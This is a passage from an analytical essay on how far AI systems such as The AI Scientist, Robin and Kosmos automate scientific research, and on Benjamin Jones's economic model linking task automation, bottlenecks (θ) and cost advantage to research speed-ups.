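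The AI Scientist did all six common research tasks, but its developers chose which results went forward, so a simple count of tasks would overstate how automated its research was. They picked three ideas from a pool of 161, then kept three of 30 experimental attempts and three of 37 drafts. They submitted the three papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and the developers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepts 32%.

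Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering, the system would have produced the same three papers along with many others, at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI wrote the papers, but the system's success rate still isn't one in three, because people chose the three best papers they could find. Someone given all 37 drafts would still have had to find the good one, and selection isn't one of the six tasks.

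It might be possible to automate the selection too. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which at first rated all three papers below the acceptance threshold because it applied the standards of a top conference. After the developers adjusted it for a workshop, it rated only the successful paper above the threshold. Three papers are too few to show whether it could have sorted all 37.

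Many of the weaknesses in the psychology research were inconsistencies between tasks, so a plan, an analysis and a section of text might each have passed a separate test. Explore Science's system produced three papers on memory and mental imagery, each taking about 17 hours and $114 of computing. Participants cost about $4,500 more. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 participants, but all three studies used the data from the first, which had 277 usable participants. Expert reviewers found that the third paper confused the 70% threshold in the registered plan with the 65% that the system applied, and that the second paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections.

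The reviewers praised the statistical methods and the clear writing. They also found misrepresented theories and claims that the data did not support.

Wehr and colleagues tested how much the system depended on catching its own errors. They removed the AI reviewers from one stage at a time and ran one of the studies three times for each stage. When they removed review of the methods, the analysis or the writing, one of the three runs for that stage failed completely. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results suggest that checking can save a project that would otherwise fail.

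Robin searched for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system reviewed more than 500 papers and proposed testing whether drugs could help retinal cells absorb debris. It then suggested 30 drugs. People tested five of them and later ten from a second round of suggestions. For the debris, they replaced the cell fragments Robin had proposed with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get.

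The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. It increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold according to the AI's analysis, but only 1.75-fold according to a human analysis of the same data. Both analyses support the conclusion that the drug works in these cells, so a test that scored only the conclusion would have given the AI full marks. The size of the effect would matter to anyone deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial. Ghareeb and colleagues tested the drug only on cells in a dish.

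### Kosmos by type of statement

Kosmos takes a dataset and an objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked experts to check each one without seeing Kosmos's code or sources. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

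| Type of statement | Accurate statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the analysis and the literature together. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably does worse on them because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

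Compounding errors could also explain why only 58% of Kosmos's synthesis statements were correct. If a synthesis statement rests on one analysis and one finding from the literature, both are correct about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Kosmos would then score 58% even if it combined correct findings properly 82% of the time, which is about as reliable as its other work. A test that gave Kosmos correct findings to combine could distinguish weak synthesis from earlier errors.

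Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at 79.4% accuracy about five would be wrong. The discovery could still hold, because some claims are only background, but a reader has to work out which claims are wrong and whether the conclusion depends on them.

Kosmos can work on subjects as different as brain chemistry and solar cells partly because people have already turned each field's physical work into a dataset. Its range therefore does not by itself show that its tasks are the same in every field. For the brain study, people operated on mice, waited at least three weeks, triggered a drop in body temperature and extracted chemicals from the brains before Kosmos received the measurements.

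### Knowledge that nobody writes down

These cases support an older objection, that research is not a bundle of separable tasks. One reason is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know but cannot fully put into words. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

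When a project is divided into tasks, written results pass from one step to the next, and knowledge that nobody wrote down can be lost. Robin, for example, wrote outlines of experiments, which people had to turn into procedures a laboratory could follow. Its analysis also relied heavily on instructions from experts. Part of that analysis is deciding which signals come from single, living cells, and scientists differ in how they decide this.

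However, a machine may be able to learn from examples what an expert can't explain. To rank Robin's suggestions, Ghareeb and colleagues asked experts to choose between pairs of drug candidates, then had an AI model turn those choices into instructions for an AI judge. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. Tacit knowledge therefore doesn't always prevent automation. It is a bigger problem for a common measure across disciplines, because learning to rank drug candidates doesn't help a judge decide where to sow grass.

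### Coordination as one more task

Someone has to decide when a project should go back to earlier work, and that decision isn't part of any single analysis or piece of writing. This is another reason to doubt that research can be separated into tasks. In a project on Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but its human collaborators found its report from after cycle eight more coherent. They rewrote the titles and summaries from that report and had Kosmos produce a final version from them.

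A defender of task lists can reply that coordination is a task too, and add it to the list. At least some coordination is routine enough to automate. Explore Science's system already has an agent that decides after each experiment whether to revise the theory, collect better data or stop. Robin almost always used its tools in the same order, so its developers replaced its flexible planning with a fixed sequence.

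Coordination would be hard to measure if it were added to the list, though. The agent that decided what to do after each experiment took about six minutes of the 17-hour psychology projects. Weighted by time, its work would count for 0.6% of the total, even though a wrong decision could waste all the work that followed.

Coordination is also hard to test separately. If an evaluator supplies correct inputs, the system has no need to return to an earlier step. The evaluator would have to plant errors, such as mislabelled samples, and check whether the system detects them and returns to the right step. This is feasible, but a system that handles planted errors well may still miss the kinds of error it makes itself.

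Whether to go back or keep going also depends on the field. If a machine-learning experiment takes an hour, a slight suspicion of a flaw is reason enough to repeat it. At Cedar Creek, starting again would take another twelve years, so an ecologist might sensibly keep going and correct for the flaw in the analysis. An AI system that had learned when to go back in one field could make serious mistakes in the other.

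Responsibility is harder still to treat as a task. Explore Science's system could have launched the psychology study with a single command, but people checked the settings and launched it themselves to ensure human oversight and ethical compliance. Testing whether AI can launch a study would therefore not show who actually does. *AutoResearch AI* argues that validation, rejecting weak ideas and accountable approval are harder to automate than searching, drafting or coding. It puts The AI Scientist at level two on its scale from zero to four because people still have to judge whether the results are valid. A task list could record who approves the work, but a better AI model would not by itself change who that is.

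### When the list goes out of date

Automation can also change which tasks exist. Barbara Ribeiro of the University of Manchester and colleagues analysed the workloads of scientists in synthetic biology, which designs and builds biological systems. According to *Study finds technology to get rid of routine tasks generates new menial tasks for scientists* in Research Professional News, they found that automation and digitalisation can add complexity and increase mundane work, a result they call a paradox.

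The newer AI systems have also created new work for people. People wrote instructions for Robin's analysis, chose between versions of figures in the psychology papers, and cleaned and labelled data for Kosmos. Checking may be the largest new task. A Kosmos report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. Checking them all at half an hour each would take at least a working week. On a task list written before these systems existed, the analysis would count as automated, but the checking would not appear.

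Updating the task list only partly solves this, because new entries make it harder to compare one year with another. Hours are easier to compare because they don't depend on how tasks are named. If AI saves a researcher ten hours of analysis a week but adds six hours of checking, the net saving is four hours.

A list based on human work may also miss how AI gets its results. Epoch AI concedes that AI might advance research in ways unlike the human workflow, and there is already some evidence of this. Few people would analyse the same data ten times independently and look for a consensus, as Robin can, or write 24 drafts of a single paper, as The AI Scientist did.

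A low task score can understate what AI can achieve with repeated attempts. Suppose AI succeeds at a task only 30% of the time but can make ten independent attempts. Multiplying the probabilities, as for the ten-step experiments that looked almost hopeless, gives a 0.7¹⁰ or roughly 3% chance that all ten fail, so at least one succeeds about 97% of the time.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on recognising the successful one. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify it. In ecology, ten predictions about a grassland may all look reasonable until someone waits to see what grows. Repetition also helps much less if every attempt makes the same mistake. A success rate of 30% could therefore be enough to automate a task in one field and be nearly useless in another.

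## From tasks back to a rate of progress: Benjamin Jones's model of research

AI's success rates on tasks and projects don't show how much faster a field would advance if AI took over some of its work. The biomedical formula gives the speedup for a single project by adding up months. Economists have a more general method, in which they treat progress as the output of research and calculate how much progress a given budget can buy.

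Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial intelligence and economic growth*, modelled automation as machines taking over tasks from people, in producing both ideas and ordinary goods. Such growth models suggest that automating research could affect the economy especially strongly. But Baumol's cost disease limits growth in these models. When some activities improve very fast and others barely change, the slow ones largely determine overall growth.

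Benjamin Jones later narrowed the question to research. In a 2025 paper, he works out how fast a laboratory, company or research institution can make progress on a fixed budget.

### Three quantities

In the model, γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks that machines do, and M is how productive machines are at those tasks on average. θ (theta) measures the strength of bottlenecks, or complementarity, which is how much slow progress on one task holds back the whole. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators, so γ was above zero long before AI. A machine does a task only if it produces more per dollar than a person would.

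The value of θ determines how the model averages the results of separate tasks. Setting θ = 1 gives the ordinary average, and θ = −1 gives the harmonic average, in which low values count for much more. As θ approaches minus infinity, only the lowest value counts. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of cancer research in which every task has a productivity of 1 until half of them become infinitely productive. The ordinary average then becomes infinite, the harmonic average rises only to 2, and the average stays at 1 if only the lowest value counts.

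Jones assumes that θ is below zero and writes the rate of progress as:

rate of progress = ζ Z^φ × [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is the outcome the research aims to improve, such as survival from a type of cancer. r(j) is the amount of task j that people or machines complete. The integral runs over all tasks, which Jones numbers from 0 to 1. The constant ζ only sets the scale. The exponent φ allows progress to become easier or harder as Z rises.

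### From a budget to a speed-up

A laboratory with a budget D has to divide it between tasks. Each unit of machine capital costs μ and produces M, so machine work costs μ/M per unit. Researchers earn a wage w and produce H, so human work costs w/H per unit. If the laboratory divides its money in the best possible way, the growth rate of Z is:

growth rate = ζ Z^(φ−1) D ÷ [γ(μ/M)^a + (1 − γ)(w/H)^a]^(1/a), where a = θ/(θ − 1)

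The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the average cost of a unit of research. Growth is therefore proportional to the budget and falls as research becomes more expensive.

The speed-up from using machines follows from comparing this with research that people do entirely by themselves. In that case γ is zero and the average cost is simply w/H. Dividing one growth rate by the other removes the budget, ζ and Z, and leaves:

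speed-up = [γC^(−a) + (1 − γ)]^(−1/a)

Here C is the machines' cost advantage, their output per dollar divided by people's output per dollar, or (M/μ) ÷ (H/w). If machines do everything, γ is 1 and the speed-up equals C. If people keep some of the tasks, the speed-up has a ceiling. As C grows without limit, C^(−a) shrinks to zero and the speed-up approaches:

ceiling = (1 − γ)^(−1/a)

At θ = −1, a is one half, so the ceiling is 4x if machines do half the tasks and 100x if they do 90%. As θ approaches minus infinity, a approaches 1 and these ceilings fall toward 2x and 10x.

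| Machines' cost advantage, C | Half of tasks, θ = −1 | Half of tasks, θ → −∞ | 90% of tasks, θ = −1 | 90% of tasks, θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 1.8x |
| 10 | 2.3x | 1.8x | 6.8x | 5.3x |
| 100 | 3.3x | 2.0x | 27.7x | 9.2x |
| Unlimited | 4x | 2x | 100x | 10x |

θ hardly matters when machines are only twice as cost-effective as people. But if they are a hundred times as cost-effective, the speed-up in one field could be three times that in another solely because θ differs, even though machines do the same 90% of tasks in both.

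### Why the same share of tasks can give 2x or 4x

If machines do half the tasks at almost no cost, the laboratory can spend all its money on the other half, so people get twice as much done on each of their tasks. As θ approaches minus infinity, every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so progress doubles and any further machine output adds nothing.

With θ = −1, plentiful machine output partly makes up for scarce human work. A biologist with unlimited simulations might choose each experiment better and learn more from it. This effect doubles the rate of progress again, to 4x. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the laboratory can spend ten times as much on each of the rest, which speeds up progress 10x, and the machine output multiplies that by another 10, to 100x.

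Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, because the law combines the speeds of a system's parts as a harmonic average. But that average already includes the time that fast parts free up for slow ones. Jones's model handles this shift separately, by letting the laboratory move its money, so it reproduces Amdahl's law only as θ approaches minus infinity. *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a limit of roughly 10x when AI speeds up 90% of the work, which therefore matches the 10x in the table. Someone who chose θ = −1 because of Amdahl's law and then let the budget shift would count the same saving twice and get 100x.

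Money also can't relieve every bottleneck. A bigger budget would not shorten an experiment like Cedar Creek, and Jones's model, unlike the biomedical formula, has no term for such waits. The model assumes, for simplicity, that people are equally productive at every task. In practice, a programmer whose work AI has taken over can't immediately start identifying seedlings. Jones also holds wages constant, on the grounds that research is only about 3% of the economy, but botanists' pay would rise if every ecology department tried to hire the same few.

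### Starting from today's research

Machines already do much of today's research, so Jones uses the present as the baseline for most of his own ceilings. He assumes that a third of research spending goes to machines, because labour's share is around two-thirds in US and OECD figures. In some examples he also assumes that machines do half of all tasks. With θ = −1, the two assumptions imply that machines are four times as cost-effective as people. The table shows his results for θ = −1 and the limits of the same formulas as θ approaches minus infinity.

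| Change from today | θ = −1 | θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25x | 1.5x |
| The same, but only for AI, which does half of those tasks | 1.44x | 1.2x |
| Machines take over every task but become no more productive | 2.25x | 1.5x |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4x | 2x |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225x | 15x |

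Improving machines at the tasks they already do has a small effect because two-thirds of the money still goes to tasks done by people. Putting ordinary machines on every task has an equally small effect, so a large speed-up requires machines that are both better and more widely used.

Jones applies this to "transformative AI", which he defines as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the change in growth that the industrial revolution brought. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do for a tenfold speed-up to be possible, however capable it was. Machines would have to become about 100 times as productive if AI took over 60% of the tasks, but only ten times as productive if it took over 80%. By this calculation, Amodei's imagined "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would fall short of a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research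 tasks needed work outside a computer.

Smaller speed-ups could still matter a great deal. Jones notes that if economy-wide productivity grew by 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, living standards would be about 50 times today's after 150 years. That growth rate is 1.44x as fast, the same acceleration as in the second row of the table.

All these figures are for the initial burst. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, some of the acceleration fades. Jones cites evidence of this for economic growth and for Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. A long-range forecast therefore needs a fourth number, the exponent φ, which governs the fading and could also differ between fields.

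### Getting γ and M from benchmarks

Jones suggests measuring γ and M with AI benchmarks, one research area at a time. An evaluator would first choose an outcome and list the tasks that lead to it, then compare AI with people on each task by output per dollar. If a person solves two problems an hour for $100 and an AI system solves ten for $20, the person solves 0.02 problems per dollar and the AI solves 0.5, so the AI's cost advantage is 25. Tasks where the advantage is at least 1 count towards γ.

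The model works with any list of tasks, coarse or fine, and the list can differ between fields. Economists could list regressions and biologists could list protein imaging. Because the lists can differ, a value of γ or M from one field can't be used for another.

Combining the task results also requires knowing θ. Suppose machines do two equally important tasks and are 100 times as cost-effective as people on one and equally cost-effective on the other. The ordinary average is 50.5, but the model's average is 3.3 if θ is −1 and 2.0 as θ approaches minus infinity. An analyst who put an ordinary benchmark average into the model could therefore overstate M many times over.

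Jones's example is PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate machine-learning papers. In early 2025 the best AI system could replicate 21% of the research tasks. If γ is 21% and θ is −1, the ceiling for replication is 1.6x, however cheap or fast AI becomes at those tasks. The 21% is out of date, and it may include tasks that AI completed only some of the time. But PaperBench also recorded how long people and AI took, which the model requires and most benchmarks omit.

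In Jones's model, γ is the share of the budget that the tasks done by machines would take if people did everything. Counting the tasks on a list is therefore not enough to measure γ, and nobody can observe it in a field that has used computers for decades. Current spending is a poor substitute because cheap machines take up a smaller share of the budget than of the tasks. In Jones's example, machines do half the tasks for a third of the money.

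Omissions from the list have the largest effect when AI can do almost everything on it. If a list has ten equally weighted tasks and machines can do nine, the ceiling at θ = −1 is 100x. If the list left out one task of the same size that only people can do, such as negotiating access to land, machines can do only nine of eleven and the ceiling is about 30x. The model assumes that the list is complete and provides no way to check this.

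### Hall's comments

According to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) used particle physics in a comment on his paper to illustrate that better machines may leave people with plenty to do. Computing power transformed some of the field's most important tasks, yet people still do a high share of the important work. One reason is that new tools can create new tasks for people, such as checking the output of AI systems like Kosmos, and these tasks limit how far γ rises. Jones also expects researchers to add steps to verify results where one error can ruin a project, so AI that could reliably check itself would remove a bottleneck.

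According to Jones, Hall also examined how to measure the shares of spending that go to people and machines. The one-third figure includes buildings and materials as well as equipment, most of which AI can't replace. The share also differs between fields. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D*, studied AI research on two computer-vision tasks and found it notably more capital-intensive than traditional research. If machines accounted for two-thirds of spending in such a field instead of one-third, making them infinitely productive at their current tasks would speed up research by 9x instead of 2.25x, again with θ = −1.

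### What is known about θ

For estimates of θ in research, Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found that θ was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. This is the best evidence that bottlenecks are common across the sciences. But the study estimated θ from differences between people in research teams, not from the effects of AI taking over tasks. A weak colleague and a slow task may not hold back a project to the same degree, and teammates can shift work between them in ways that aren't possible between a laboratory and its microscope.

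Jones also argues from history. A computer takes about a minute to do the calculations behind one large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. In his talk, he added that computers now do about 10¹⁷ times as many calculations per dollar as they did 50 years ago, while productivity in the economy has only tripled. A very low θ would explain both facts, but so would ideas becoming harder to find over the same decades, which φ represents in the model. It is hard to separate the two explanations using this history. Jones concedes that it is also hard to know how to measure progress in economics.

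Other researchers have estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how readily research organisations replace people with capital as prices change. A value below 1 means that the two are complements. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated σ at 0.7 to 0.8 in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, using US data from 1968 to 2019 and measuring output by patent applications. If the range of tasks that machines do stays fixed, θ = 1 − 1/σ, which gives a θ between −0.43 and −0.25. This conversion is rough because computers took over many research tasks during those years. The estimate also covers the whole country rather than separate fields.

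Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research to find out whether a shortage of computing power would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. They studied four companies between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that computing power and employees are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. Useful experiments have to be close in size to a company's largest models, and those models grew so quickly that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that people and experiments can't replace each other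 at all.

Both estimates rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The next table converts all these estimates into ceilings on the speed-up over all-human research.

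| Estimate | θ | Ceiling if machines do half the tasks | Ceiling if machines do 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, counting experiments (σ ≈ 0) | −∞ | 2x | 10x |
| Median field, cited by Jones | −1 | 4x | 100x |
| Growiec and colleagues, σ = 0.7 | −0.43 | 10x | about 2,150x |
| Growiec and colleagues, σ = 0.8 | −0.25 | 32x | 100,000x |
| Whitfill and Wu, counting computing power (σ = 2.58) | 0.61 | None | None |

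The estimates measure different things, so the table does not show the range of uncertainty for any one field. But a forecaster who used the wrong estimate in Jones's model could be off by orders of magnitude. Changing the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the last ceiling almost fiftyfold.

Estimating today's speed-up may be easier than estimating the ceiling. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that researchers who produce about eight times as much code with AI are 2.83 times as productive overall, almost regardless of σ. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so each hour of coding must have become more than eight times as productive to yield the observed output. But the extra code is also worth less. At about eight times the output, these two effects nearly cancel. This kind of calculation starts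 from what people have already produced, so it can't show how far the speed-up will go.

An experiment could measure θ more directly. Jones suggests varying the inputs to individual tasks within a benchmark and observing the effect on the final result. For example, an evaluator could give some research teams a strong AI system for analysis only and others the same system for both analysis and design, then compare how many projects each group finished. Repeating this in several fields would show whether θ differs between them, which matters most for forecasts about very capable AI.

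### Separate numbers for each field

Jones recommends applying the model to each field separately. He expects extremely capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all the work there is thinking. He thinks the speed-up may be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks. A forecaster comparing fields this way would need values of γ, M and θ for each field, along with the task-by-task results behind them.

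Unlike a plain count of tasks, the model has a rule for adding up results, so two fields with different task lists can have comparable rates of progress per dollar. But automating the same number of tasks can speed up the two fields by different amounts, because θ may differ between them.

Combining the fields into one figure raises the problem of bottlenecks again. In what Jones calls the "double bottleneck", slow tasks hold back each area of research, and slow areas then hold back the economy. Health works similarly, since curing heart disease extends life only until something else causes death. Suppose AI makes progress 100 times as fast in half of all fields and leaves the other half unchanged. An outcome that depends equally on all fields, with θ = −1 at this level too, would improve only about twice as fast, while one that depends only on the fast fields would improve 100 times as fast.
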